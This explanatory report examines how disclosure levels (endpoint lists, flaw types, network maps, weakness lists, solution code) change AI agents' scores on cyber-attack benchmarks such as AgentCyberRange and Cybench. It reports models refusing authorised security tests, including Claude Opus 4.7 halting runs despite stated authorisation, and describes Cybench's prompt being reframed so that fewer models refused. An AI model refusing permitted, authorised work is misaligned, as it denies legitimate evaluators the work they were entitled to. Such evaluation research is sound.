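# How the information given to an AI agent at the start changes its score in cyber evaluations

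## What can an agent be told before a cyber evaluation begins?

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI system can find and attack weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers, government institutes and academic groups run these tests to estimate what a model could do for an attacker, or for a defender who wants to find the same weaknesses first. The system being tested is usually an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line, until it finishes or its budget ends. Evaluators start the agent with a written prompt. Some give only the target's address, while others add information such as the flaw's location or type, a crash report or a patch. A fixed amount of such information is called a disclosure level, and several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method) run the same tasks at more than one level.

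Human security testers faced the same choice long before language models existed. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, notes that testers usually test an organisation from outside before they test it from inside. If they reversed the order, they would start the outside test knowing more about the network than a real outsider would, which would make the result less valid.

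### The parts of an evaluation

Besides the agent, an evaluation needs a target, a goal, a budget and a verifier. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and memory. The target is a vulnerable program, website or network that evaluators run in isolation from real systems. The goal is an outcome that only a successful attack can produce, often the retrieval of a secret string. The budget limits the agent's steps, time or attempts. The verifier is the program that decides from evidence in the target whether the agent succeeded. For example, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allows 150 steps and two hours for a web task, and its verifier counts a database attack as successful only if the agent has read a random string that the evaluators planted there.

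### One flaw, four descriptions

In a hypothetical evaluation, the target is a small web shop where customers log in and search their past orders by keyword. The search has one flaw, which is that the software pastes the keyword straight into a database command. A carefully written keyword can therefore change the command and return data that the customer should never see. Security specialists call this SQL injection. The evaluators hide a secret string in the database, and the agent succeeds if it reads the string.

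Suppose first that the agent receives only the shop's address. This is the zero-day setting, in which the agent starts with no information about the specific vulnerability. It has to explore the shop by opening an account, placing an order and noticing that a search exists. The shop may have dozens of endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests. The agent has to probe them for many types of flaw, recognise a suspicious response and use it to build an attack.

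If the evaluators also tell the agent that the vulnerable endpoint is the order search, it no longer has to explore the shop to find it. The agent still has to work out which part of the request is unsafe and in what way, and it can waste its whole budget on the wrong type of flaw. Naming the vulnerability type, SQL injection, removes that risk. The agent then has to find a form of the attack that works against this shop's filters and database.

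A full report also explains the cause, names the unsafe input and includes a proof of concept, which is an input or script that triggers the vulnerability. In the shop, the proof of concept might be a keyword that makes the database return an error. That error doesn't reveal the secret string, so the agent must still produce an exploit, an attack that uses the vulnerability to achieve a security effect, in this case reading the string.

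If the shop ran on widely used software, its flaw might also have a CVE, the public identifier of a known vulnerability, which usually comes with a short description. In the one-day setting, the agent receives this description and faces an unpatched target. The name depends on what the agent receives, not on the age of the flaw. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 publicly known vulnerabilities that runs both in this setting and in one where the agent doesn't get the description.

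The most an agent can be given, beyond the full report, is the solution itself. *Configuration Validation*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide for people who build evaluations, recommends a version of each task that supplies a working solution script. The score on this version depends very little on the agent's ability, so any score below perfect points to a fault in the evaluation.

### The kinds of information and the work they remove

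Evaluators can disclose more than the shop example covers. They can also give an agent crash reports and patches when the target is software with available source code, or maps and passwords when it is a network of many machines.

| Information | What the agent receives | Work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The endpoint, file or function with the flaw | Exploring the application or searching the code |
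| Vulnerability type | The class of the flaw, such as SQL injection | Testing for other classes |
| Cause | The programming mistake behind the flaw | Working out why the target misbehaves |
| Crash trace | The chain of functions that led to a crash | Much of the search through the source code |
| Triggering input | A proof of concept | Reproducing the flaw, but not building an exploit |
| Patch | The code change that repaired the flaw | Finding the location and much of the diagnosis |
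| Network map | Subnets, hosts and the machines that connect them | Part of the reconnaissance inside the network |
| Credentials | A password or key, or the place where one lies | Breaking into a machine or gaining privileges on it |
| Scoring rule | The evidence that the verifier accepts | Guessing which results count |
| Authorisation | A statement that the test is permitted | No technical work, but it can prevent refusals |

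Giving an agent the source code tells it a lot about the target. Testers call a test white-box when they have the code and black-box when they can only observe the running system from outside. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, point out that professional testers often work black-box, which limits how far results from white-box benchmarks apply to their work. Information about location also differs between the two cases, since a file name helps an agent that can open the file but does little for one that sees only web pages.

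The scoring rule and the authorisation statement are easy to overlook because evaluators commonly give them at every level. Liu and colleagues print their prompts in full, and only one block of hints changes between levels. Even an agent whose only hint is the website's address learns from the rest of the prompt that the site may contain vulnerabilities, which tools are available and what counts as proof of each type of flaw. The rules of proof are, in effect, a list of flaw types to try. An outsider who found the same website would have none of this information, so "address only" describes only the hints in the prompt.

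Authorisation matters because a model may refuse to attack anything, which lowers its score even if it has the skill to succeed. In early trials for *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) met refusals, so they changed the opening of their prompt to present the agent as a cybersecurity expert assessing a system's vulnerabilities. After that, only two of their eight models still refused on ethical grounds.

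An agent may also have information that nobody disclosed to it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute builds its tests, the speaker says that solutions to public hacking challenges are effectively leaked online because competitors write them up. A model may have read them in training, and an agent with web access may find them during the test. A disclosure level therefore sets only the minimum information an agent has.

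### Harder targets and better tools

Evaluators can also change a score without changing what the agent is told, and published comparisons do not always separate the two kinds of change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Cyber* introduces a software package for building variants of an evaluation that differ in their prompts or in the actions available to the agent. According to the institute's *Evaluation Configuration*, each variant inherits the settings of the parent evaluation unless the evaluator overrides them. An evaluator can therefore change only what the agent is told, by adding a hint to the prompt, or make the target harder without changing the prompt, by adding protections to the vulnerable service.

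The target can have a large effect on an agent's score, as results from ExploitGym show. In this benchmark, agents must turn a proof of concept into a full exploit. Yan reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos exploited 157 of the benchmark's 898 vulnerabilities with standard system defences off, and 45 with them on. The model had as much information about the flaws in both cases, but the defences gave it more to overcome after it found a way to trigger a flaw.

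Tools can affect the score even more. Yan also describes Incalmo, a scaffold that lets a model plan in broad actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and leaves the exact commands to specialised helper agents. Claude Sonnet 4 reached critical data in 3 of 40 simulated networks with an earlier scaffold and in 37 of 40 with Incalmo. Tools can overlap with disclosure, since one of Incalmo's services suggests possible next steps to the model, much as a hint would. Unlike a hint, which comes from what the evaluators knew about the target before the run, a tool has to work from what the agent discovers during it. Web search is harder to classify because it is a tool that may return a published solution.

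### Cybench and its subtasks

Evaluators can also divide a task into scored steps, which doesn't by itself give the agent any more information. ExploitBench, another benchmark in Yan's survey, gives every agent the same bug description and patch, then records how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to full control of the program. The steps make the score more detailed without changing the agent's task.

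Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues, took 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams attack prepared systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In unguided mode, the agent received the task description and any starter files, and was scored only on whether it captured the flag. In subtask mode, it answered a series of questions leading up to the flag, which allowed finer scoring but also gave the agent information about the path to it. In one task, which involved a login page with a one-time password, the agent first had to identify the file containing the account credentials, then the file containing the flaw in the password check, then the faulty operator in that file, and so on.

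These questions are hints as well as measurements, because the agent learns from them that leaked credentials exist and that the password check has a flaw. The question about the faulty operator includes the name of the file that the agent had to identify in the previous question. In a run that Zhang and colleagues published, GPT-4o failed to identify the file, received its name in the next question and went on to capture the flag. The agent received information in stages during the run, whereas a disclosure level fixes that information at the start.

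The two modes yield three measures: whether the unguided agent captured the flag, whether the guided agent captured it, and what fraction of the questions the guided agent answered. The results below come from one attempt per task. The models tested date from 2024, so the results are now useful for understanding the method but not for judging what current agents can do.

| Model | Flag captured, unguided | Flag captured, with subtasks | Subtasks solved |
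|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Four models captured more flags with the subtasks, three captured fewer and one captured the same number. Each of the three declines was 2.5 percentage points, or one task, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts per task with each of four scaffolds, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The subtasks raised the score in six of these eight combinations of model and scaffold and left it unchanged in the other two.

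The step budgets also differed. An unguided agent had 15 steps in total, while a guided agent had five per question, or 25 for the five-question login task. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra steps rather than the hints. On the hardest task, the questions pointed to the right kind of cryptographic attack, but no model managed to carry it out.

Cybench is still used, mostly just to test whether an agent captures the flag. The UK AI Security Institute's maintained version has 39 of the 40 tasks (the login task was left out because of a licensing problem) and uses a prompt variant called "hard" by default. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of attack and defence agents, used that variant with two tools and up to three submissions per task.

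### Why benchmarks use several levels

One reason to give agents more information is to adjust difficulty. If nearly every agent scores zero when given only the target's address, evaluators cannot use the test to rank them. Extra information makes some tasks solvable, and evaluators can remove it as agents improve instead of building new targets. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's version of *CyberGym*, a benchmark built on flaws in open-source software, treats the levels with the least information as the hardest.

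The other reason to use several levels is to diagnose why an agent fails. Yan observes that an agent that found and reproduced a flaw but could not exploit it gets the same zero as an agent that never found the flaw. Evaluators can distinguish the two by comparing results across levels. If an agent fails at the web shop with only the address but regularly succeeds when also given the endpoint, with the same budget and tools, then exploration was the obstacle. Liu and colleagues write that their level with the vulnerable addresses "separates endpoint exploration from exploitation". Evaluators could instead score each stage of the work, but Conde and colleagues object that this can tie the agent to a workflow fixed in advance. Changing what the agent is told leaves it free to choose its own route.

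Evaluators can make a task easier by adding any combination of helpful information, but to find the step at which an agent fails, they have to add one kind at a time and hold everything else constant. If a level adds both a patch and a crash trace and the score rises, evaluators can tell that the added information helped, but not which of the two the agent needed.

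## How much does it help to know where a web application is vulnerable?

To measure how much knowing a flaw's location helps an agent, evaluators have to disclose the location and change nothing else. The web track of AgentCyberRange, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues at Fudan University released in June 2026, comes close to this. They ran six agents on the same applications with only the address, then with a list of the vulnerable endpoints, and then with the type of each flaw added to the list. The endpoints nearly doubled the agents' average score, while the types added little. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly because they don't reach the vulnerable part of the application. In *Watching Agents Work*, Koyalwar came to nearly the opposite conclusion after reading failed runs on smaller targets.

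### Fifteen applications with 110 flaws

The targets are 15 real web applications, including the publishing system WordPress, the forum software phpBB and the generative AI workflow builder ComfyUI. They contain 110 listed vulnerabilities of 17 types. Of these, 56 are one-day flaws, which were already public, and 18 are zero-day flaws, which were not. The researchers planted the other 36. An agent that starts with only an application's address is in the zero-day setting for all 110, although it may have learned about some of the public ones in training.

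The planted flaws are meant to test exploration. In WordPress, for example, Liu and colleagues removed a check on file paths from a function in the administration area. An agent has to get into that area, find the function and try unusual file paths to discover that the check is missing. They left out any flaw that an outsider could exploit only by knowing the source code.

Each agent paired a model with a command-line coding tool, usually one made by the model's developer. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran in Claude Code. All six agents had the same security tools and ran three times at each disclosure level.

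Each run covers a whole application, so the agent has 150 steps for all of that application's flaws. Applications average about seven flaws, but the blogging system Mogu-Blog-v2 has 16, so the agent has about nine steps per flaw there, including exploration. Time was less of a constraint, since the average run ended well before the two-hour limit at every level.

The verifier first confirms the effect of the agent's proof of concept, for example that a pop-up window opens when someone visits the affected page. It then compares the address the agent attacked with the endpoint on the researchers' list. Without the second check, an agent could read the database through one endpoint and get credit for a flaw in another. But the check also means that a real flaw outside the list earns nothing. GPT-5.5 discovered a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI that lets an attacker write files outside the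 intended folder, and this didn't count towards its score.

### What the agent learns at each level

At the lowest disclosure level, the agent receives the application's address and no hints. The prompt instructs it to keep looking until its budget runs out. But the scoring rules list types of flaw to try, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting (making a site run an attacker's script in a visitor's browser) and server-side request forgery (making the server send a request of the attacker's choosing). For SQL injection, the agent is also given the name of the database table that holds the planted string.

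The rules are the same at all three levels, so they don't by themselves explain why scores differ between levels. But they may make every score higher than it would be for an agent given only the address.

The next level adds a numbered list of the flaws, giving the full address of each vulnerable endpoint. The list shows the agent how many flaws count, so it can tell when it has finished. The agent also knows that each address is worth further effort after a failed attack. An address can even suggest the type of flaw. In the printed example, one address belongs to a function that saves a chart and the other to a function that saves a canvas. An experienced tester might well have guessed correctly from the addresses alone that both flaws are stored cross-site scripting, in which the application saves the attacker's script and later runs it in a visitor's browser.

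The highest level adds the type of each flaw to the list. The agent still doesn't learn which part of the request is unsafe, what mistake the programmers made or what a working attack looks like.

### Scores with the address, the endpoints and the types

The table compares the levels on two measures, both given as percentages. The three-run average is the mean share of the 110 flaws that an agent exploited per run. The any-of-three rate is the share it exploited in at least one of its three runs. The last row is the mean of the six agents.

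| Model | Three-run average: address only | Endpoints added | Types also added | Any-of-three rate: address only | Endpoints added | Types also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.06 | 32.12 | 33.03 | 28.18 | 47.27 | 43.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.55 | 20.61 | 23.94 | 26.36 | 34.55 | 38.18 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.42 | 21.52 | 20.00 | 20.91 | 33.64 | 41.82 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.18 | 14.85 | 14.85 | 15.45 | 26.36 | 25.45 |
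| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.18 | 14.55 | 20.61 | 18.18 | 30.00 | 43.64 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.03 | 12.12 | 10.00 | 8.18 | 18.18 | 17.27 |
| Mean | 10.40 | 19.29 | 20.40 | 19.55 | 31.67 | 35.00 |

The endpoint list raised every agent's score on both measures. GPT-5.5 had the highest three-run average at every level. Across three runs on 110 flaws, it succeeded in 53 of 330 attempts (16.06%) without the endpoints, 106 (32.12%) with them, and 109 (33.03%) when it also had the types. Kimi-2.6 gained fewer percentage points but quadrupled its very low score. Across the six agents, the mean any-of-three rate rose by 12.12 percentage points with the endpoints and by another 3.33 with the types.

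Liu and colleagues also write that the endpoints raised the success rate by as much as 21.81 points, but the largest gain in their full results is 19.09 points, for GPT-5.5 on the any-of-three rate. The chart they cite for the claim shows the three-run average, on which the largest gain is 16.06 points, also for GPT-5.5. The figures in the table are therefore the ones to use.

The effect of disclosing the types is much less certain. Disclosure raised the three-run average for three agents, left it unchanged for GLM-5.1 and slightly lowered it for the other two. Chance could easily produce differences this small, because scores vary a lot from run to run. For example, with the types disclosed, Qwen-3.7-Max scored 12.73% on the single-attempt measure but averaged 20.00% over three runs.

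Two models account for the rise in the mean any-of-three rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro exploited 15 more flaws with the types than with the endpoints alone, and Qwen-3.7-Max nine more, while the other four agents together exploited two fewer. With the types, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5.5's any-of-three rate, although its average run was still far weaker.

The effect may be small partly because the agent already has much of this information. It can read scoring rules that list the main types of flaw, and it can sometimes guess the right one from the address. Liu and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that knowing the type doesn't guarantee a working exploit. Both explanations could be true, and the benchmark cannot separate them because its scoring rules are the same at every level.

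The agents didn't finish sooner with the extra information. Their runs averaged 43 minutes with the address alone, 41 with the endpoints and 44 with the types as well. Since they are instructed in the prompt to continue until the budget runs out, they presumably used the steps saved on exploration for further attacks.

### Do agents fail because they don't reach the flaw?

Liu and colleagues think this is the main reason. In the failed runs they examined, agents often stayed on surface pages and common routes and missed endpoints that belong to longer workflows. The researchers also sorted the flaws by depth, the number of interactions needed to get from the start page to the vulnerable endpoint. GPT-5.5, the only agent in this analysis, detected 35% of the flaws at depth 2 but only 11% at depth 6.

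Difficulty with exploration could explain the decline, since an agent can't attack an endpoint it hasn't reached. But deeper flaws may also be harder to exploit. If a flaw appears only after a customer has logged in and placed an order, the agent may have to repeat those steps for every new attempt. Comparing the decline with and without the endpoint list would help separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues don't publish that comparison.

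The differences between runs also suggest that exploration depends partly on luck. Given only the address, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 different flaws over three runs, but only 17 of them in more than one run. It exploited each of the 31 in an average of 1.7 runs. Given the list of endpoints, it exploited 52 flaws, each in an average of 2.0 runs. The list therefore helped the agent exploit more flaws and made it somewhat more consistent.

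Part of the gain may have a cause other than better exploration, because the list also directs the agent to the flaws that the verifier accepts. With only the address, an agent can spend 40 steps on a real flaw that isn't on the researchers' list and get no credit, as GPT-5.5's discovery in ComfyUI shows. Liu and colleagues give no total for such discoveries, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from avoiding them.

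The shared budget has a similar effect. An agent may be able to find an endpoint but run out of steps first because the application has a dozen other flaws. In the results, this looks the same as being unable to explore. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer budgets might raise success rates, but they didn't test how the gap between levels changes with the budget.

Even with the endpoint list, GPT-5.5 exploited only about a third of the flaws in an average run, and 58 of the 110 went unexploited in all three runs. Some of these failures may still involve discovery, because the agent has to identify the unsafe part of the request and may need an account or particular data before the endpoint responds properly. In other cases, it may have run out of steps before trying the flaw. Still, more failures remained than the list removed, which suggests that exploration is a large obstacle for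 the agents and that exploitation within the budget is at least as large.

### An audit with one failure of discovery

Koyalwar works at the security company ProjectDiscovery and presented his audit at the BSides Las Vegas conference in August 2026. He tested Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and four open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. He took the targets from Argus, a benchmark of 60 vulnerable web applications, and discarded six that were broken. The agents received a short prompt without hints or source code. The open models together solved 52 of the remaining 54 targets, and the Anthropic models together solved 48. Kimi K3 solved 45, the most of any open model.

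Koyalwar then read 54 failed runs by hand (coincidentally also the number of targets) and compared them with the raw logs. He classed only one as a failure to find the flaw. In 46 others, the agent had attacked the right flaw but couldn't complete the attack. He doesn't explain in his written account what went wrong in the remaining seven.

Details from individual runs support the pattern. In one run, the agent named the relevant CVE and the right technique three times in 40 turns, but did something else each time. Another agent worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it left one character unencoded. A third read the correct host name in a configuration file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong host. Koyalwar also saw little systematic exploration in the successful runs. The agents usually looked at an endpoint and correctly guessed the type of flaw.

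Pensar, the company that built Argus, had reported something similar. *Introducing Apex* (2026) describes running its scaffold, Apex, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The agent solved 21 of the 60 targets, and "last-mile execution" was the most common reason for failure. In one case, it reached the cloud service that held the credentials it needed but failed to extract them. ProjectDiscovery, which also sells a security agent, solved 51 of the 60 targets when its agent was given only their addresses. In most of the nine failures, the agent reached the spending limit of $20 per target, and the company believes the agent was on the right track in those cases. Both companies have a commercial interest in describing failures as near successes, so Koyalwar's reading of general-purpose models carries more weight.

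Koyalwar's 54 failures probably aren't all the failures in his study. Kimi K3 missed nine targets, and two models from another family solved 32 and 26, which adds another 50 failures if both faced all 54 targets. Koyalwar calls the runs he read the "admissible set" but doesn't state the criteria for including them, so the selection may have favoured one kind of failure.

He also cautions that an agent may have the necessary skill but fail to finish because its prompt, budget or number of attempts didn't bring that skill out. Evaluators call this insufficient elicitation. His two methods of separating missing skill from insufficient elicitation gave results that differed by a factor of about five. The audit is therefore better evidence that agents found the flaws than of why they couldn't exploit them.

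### Does the size of the target explain the conflict?

Application size is a plausible explanation. ProjectDiscovery describes each Argus target as a self-contained application with one planted flaw, or one chain of flaws, that leads to a flag, so an agent has relatively few places to look. WordPress is a full product, and most of its many functions have no listed flaw. None of these accounts gives the number of endpoints per application, so the difference in size is an inference from the descriptions.

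*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, gives more direct evidence. Agents attacked nine capture-the-flag challenges one at a time, and also had to search the whole domain that hosted them. In the broader search, they no longer solved all nine challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Irregular attributes this to the agents jumping between parts of the domain and testing for superficial problems without following up promising leads. The vulnerable applications were the same in both cases, so the wider search was enough to make the agents perform worse.

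Hints also helped on a much larger target in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), where ten professional testers and several agents searched a university's live network. The professionals found 49 valid flaws in total, but none of them found more than 13. Most of them reported the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws appeared in only one or two reports, which suggests that humans also find it hard to explore a target this large.

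The researchers then selected four flaws that humans had found and their own agent, ARTEMIS with GPT-5, had missed. They had the agent look for each flaw at five levels of information, from only the host to detailed hints, with up to two hours per level. It found all four at least once. It found three with the most detailed hints and one with only the host. With little information, the agent often reported minor flaws on the same host without finding the intended one. The researchers concluded that it had trouble recognising vulnerable patterns but could carry out the attacks.

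That conclusion rests on one attempt at each flaw with each level of hints, and the results are erratic. For example, the agent found a flaw in a remote-control console when it was told only the host, but not when it had the most detailed hints. The paper's text and table also differ on which hints led to this discovery. The trial shows that an agent can miss a flaw in a large network and exploit it after a hint, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose only flaws that the agent had missed.

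Several other differences between AgentCyberRange and Argus affect the results in the same direction as size. The first is how they score agents. On Argus, an agent solves the target by finding one route to the flag. In AgentCyberRange, it has to exploit every flaw on a list, and each one it doesn't reach lowers its score. An agent that explores half of an application could therefore appear to explore well on Argus but poorly on AgentCyberRange.

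Argus also accepts any route to the flag. Koyalwar found that half of all successful runs departed from the intended path, some of them by using a different exploit. On six targets, agents got the flag without exploiting anything, in one case after an ordinary purchase. The AgentCyberRange verifier would reject an attack on an unlisted endpoint, so an agent there has to find particular flaws, which makes it a harder test of exploration.

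The prompts differ as well. On Argus, ProjectDiscovery asks its agent to complete a capture-the-flag challenge at the given address, which implies that a solution exists and gives the agent good reason to keep testing a suspicious endpoint. Pensar also built eight of the 60 targets as chains of three to seven flaws, so an agent can find the first flaw quickly and still fail at a later one.

The two bodies of evidence therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Agents seem to find flaws easily in small applications with a single goal, but miss many in large ones where they have to look for several at once. Agents also fail at exploitation in both. Whether finding or exploiting flaws is the bottleneck depends on the kind of target, the budget and the scoring method.

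Newer models might benefit less from being told the vulnerable endpoint, but Koyalwar's audit doesn't show whether they do. He ran later versions of three models from AgentCyberRange (Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2) only without hints. He couldn't test Anthropic's more capable Mythos and Fable models because their safeguards blocked the work, even after he had applied for access through a verification process. Giving agents on Argus the vulnerable endpoint at the start would test his conclusion directly. Their scores should hardly change, because they were already finding it.

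## How much does a network map or a list of weaknesses help inside a multi-host network?

An attacker who breaks into a web application usually controls only one machine, and the data they want may be on another. Moving from there to other hosts and gaining privileges on them is called post-exploitation. In AgentCyberRange's post-exploitation tests, a map of the network didn't improve the agents' average score, but a list of the network's weaknesses raised it considerably.

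Suppose the web shop runs on a server inside a company network of 20 hosts, divided into subnets. Machines in different subnets can't normally connect to each other. An attacker who controls the shop's server has to find out which other hosts exist and which of them connect two subnets. Most of the hosts will be of no use, so the attacker also has to work out which ones are worth attacking and what weakness each has. The weakness may be a software flaw or a password that can be found on another machine. The order of attack also matters, because the attacker can't reach a database in the innermost subnet without first controlling a machine that connects to that subnet.

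### Eight simulated company networks

The post-exploitation track contains eight cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, with 156 hosts in total. According to Liu and colleagues, only 43 hosts belong to an attack path. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range has 15 to 23 hosts in three to seven subnets, and only a few machines, called pivot hosts, connect one subnet to another. To move deeper into the network, the agent has to take over a pivot host and send its traffic through it.

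Some ranges also have defences, such as antivirus software or a simulated defender who reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Some hosts restart periodically, so the agent loses access to them unless it has set up a way back in.

The agent has 500 steps and two hours per range. To prove that it controls a host, it writes a marker file there. If the task requires administrator privileges, the file must be in a protected folder. The verifier checks the hosts for these files.

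At the lowest disclosure level, the agent receives the addresses of one or more entry points and no hints. As on the web track, it still learns useful information from the rest of the prompt, including that more hosts lie behind the entry points, that some entry points may be decoys and that reaching many hosts usually scores better than gaining full control of one. The prompt also lists tools for tunnelling through a compromised machine and gives a suggested order of work. Despite the track's name, the agent starts outside the network and has to break into the first machine by itself.

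The next level adds the topology. In the printed example, this is a list of the subnets and pivot hosts that doesn't show which other machines are decoys. The list may be incomplete, since it gives five subnets for a range that Liu and colleagues elsewhere say has seven.

The highest level adds the vulnerable services, with their addresses, software versions and CVEs or other weaknesses. It can also include misconfigurations and the locations of leaked passwords. The agent therefore learns which hosts to attack and how they are vulnerable.

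### Scores with the entry address, the map and the weaknesses

The table shows the three-run average and the any-of-three rate, both as percentages, for the same six agents as on the web track. The last row is their mean.

| Model | Three-run average: entry address only | Topology added | Weaknesses also added | Any-of-three rate: entry address only | Topology added | Weaknesses also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
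| GPT-5.5 | 31.71 | 32.51 | 46.34 | 43.90 | 43.90 | 68.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.04 | 10.56 | 30.08 | 21.95 | 21.95 | 41.46 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 13.02 | 12.98 | 17.88 | 19.51 | 26.83 | 24.39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.20 | 10.56 | 16.24 | 19.51 | 14.63 | 34.15 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.37 | 10.56 | 14.66 | 19.51 | 19.51 | 26.83 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 5.68 | 6.51 | 13.02 | 12.20 | 9.76 | 21.95 |
| Mean | 14.84 | 13.95 | 23.04 | 22.76 | 22.76 | 36.18 |

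Giving the agent the network topology did not change the mean any-of-three rate (0.00 percentage points), and adding the list of weaknesses then raised it by 13.42 points. On the web track, the list of vulnerable endpoints had already raised the rate by 12.12 points.

The any-of-three rates are all consistent with 41 scored targets, although Liu and colleagues count 43 hosts on the attack paths and don't explain the difference. Assuming 41 targets, GPT-5.5 compromised 18 without hints, 18 with the topology and 28 with the weaknesses. With the topology, Qwen-3.7-Max gained three targets, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost two and Kimi-2.6 lost one, while the other three agents' totals stayed the same. The mean didn't change because these gains and losses happened to cancel out. Changes this small could easily be chance, so the topology may have had a modest effect in either direction.

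The list of weaknesses had a much clearer effect. It raised the three-run average for all six agents and the any-of-three rate for all but Qwen-3.7-Max, which lost one target. GPT-5.5 gained ten targets, and Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained eight each.

Even so, the 41 targets aren't independent tests, because an agent that fails at a pivot host can't reach anything behind it. One hint that gets it past that host may add several targets to its score. Liu and colleagues don't break down the results at each level by range, so we can't tell whether the gain came from many small improvements or from getting past a few pivot hosts.

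Claude Opus 4.7's scores call for extra caution because Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons, even though it was told in the prompt that all actions were authorised. They don't make clear how many of the refusals occurred at each level. The agent's runs with the topology also averaged only 70 minutes, compared with 92 without hints and 95 with the weaknesses. Its lower average score over three runs with the topology may therefore have little to do with the topology itself.

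### Why did the map add so little?

Liu and colleagues argue that an agent with a map still has to match the information to particular hosts, set up a route through the pivots and chain several attacks. In the failed runs they examined, agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. A map that doesn't mark these decoys can't prevent this, and may even lead the agent to try more of them.

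Agents can also discover much of the topology themselves. Liu and colleagues describe a run without hints in which GPT-5.5 broke into the entry server and found an administrator's password in a database there. It then tunnelled into the second subnet, took over another host and scanned the third subnet from it. The agent didn't complete the range because it lacked credentials for the last service, which a list of subnets wouldn't have supplied.

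Another likely reason is that some agents never got far enough to use the map. Liu and colleagues report that in some ranges even the best agents made no progress beyond the entry point. A map is of little use to an agent stuck there, but the list of weaknesses includes the flaw in the entry server. Part of the gain at the highest level may therefore come from getting into the network rather than moving through it.

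The levels make these explanations hard to separate. The network track has no equivalent of the web track's endpoint list, because the topology level doesn't identify the vulnerable hosts and the next level identifies both the hosts and their flaws. An intermediate level that listed only the vulnerable hosts would show how much decoys lower agents' scores. Giving every agent control of the entry server at the start would show how much of the gain comes from being told about the entry flaw.

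Even with the weaknesses disclosed, GPT-5.5 compromised fewer than half of the targets in an average run. The 120-minute limit may have held back some of the weaker agents, since GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6 averaged more than 100 minutes at every information level.

### The wiki that agents didn't search

A network map leaves out steps that an attack can require, as one failed attack path shows. The path starts with a vulnerable server running Confluence, a widely used company wiki. After taking over the server, the agent has to recover a login for the wiki and find credentials for GitLab, which stores source code, in the wiki's pages. In GitLab, the agent can read the code of a file-sharing application on another host, find a previously unknown flaw in it and use that flaw to take over the host.

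The agents compromised the Confluence server but didn't search the wiki systematically, so they missed the rest of the path. No agent completed the path when given only the entry address. Liu and colleagues also tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, with the same prompt, tools and budget. It could do basic reconnaissance and test for flaws, but it also failed to look for credentials and internal knowledge.

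A network map might show the agent that the GitLab server exists, but not that its password is in the wiki. The highest disclosure level can include the location of a leaked password, which would remove this obstacle. Liu and colleagues don't report whether any agent completed this path with that help, so the later code audit or exploit may also have been an obstacle.

### Hints and solution code in OpenAI's cyber range

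OpenAI varied a different kind of help in a cyber range with two scenarios, which it introduced in its April 2025 *o3 and o4 mini system card*, a report on the two models' tests and safeguards. In Online Retailer, the agent has to reach sensitive data in a small shop's cloud storage. The intended path runs from a first Linux machine to a server that builds and deploys software, then to the shop's web server and finally to the cloud. Simple Privilege Escalation has only two machines, and the agent has to use a password from one to enter the other and gain administrator privileges there.

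OpenAI ran both scenarios under three conditions. Without help, the agent received the goal and a key to log in to the first machine. With hints, it also received a rough plan. In the third condition, it received part of a program that carries out the attack. Unlike the agents in AgentCyberRange, these agents had access to a machine inside the network from the start.

o3 and o4-mini failed both scenarios with or without hints, but solved them with high or fairly high accuracy when given the solution code. OpenAI found the same pattern in July 2025 when it repeated the test with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks.

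The intermediate milestones show more than these final scores. In Online Retailer, the models without help found the build server and the web server but seldom got the web server's login details. With hints, they reliably found the login page and the credentials but couldn't find a way to run code on the web server. With the solution code, o3 and o4-mini got past this point. The plan therefore helped the models choose the right machines in the right order, but not carry out the hardest attack.

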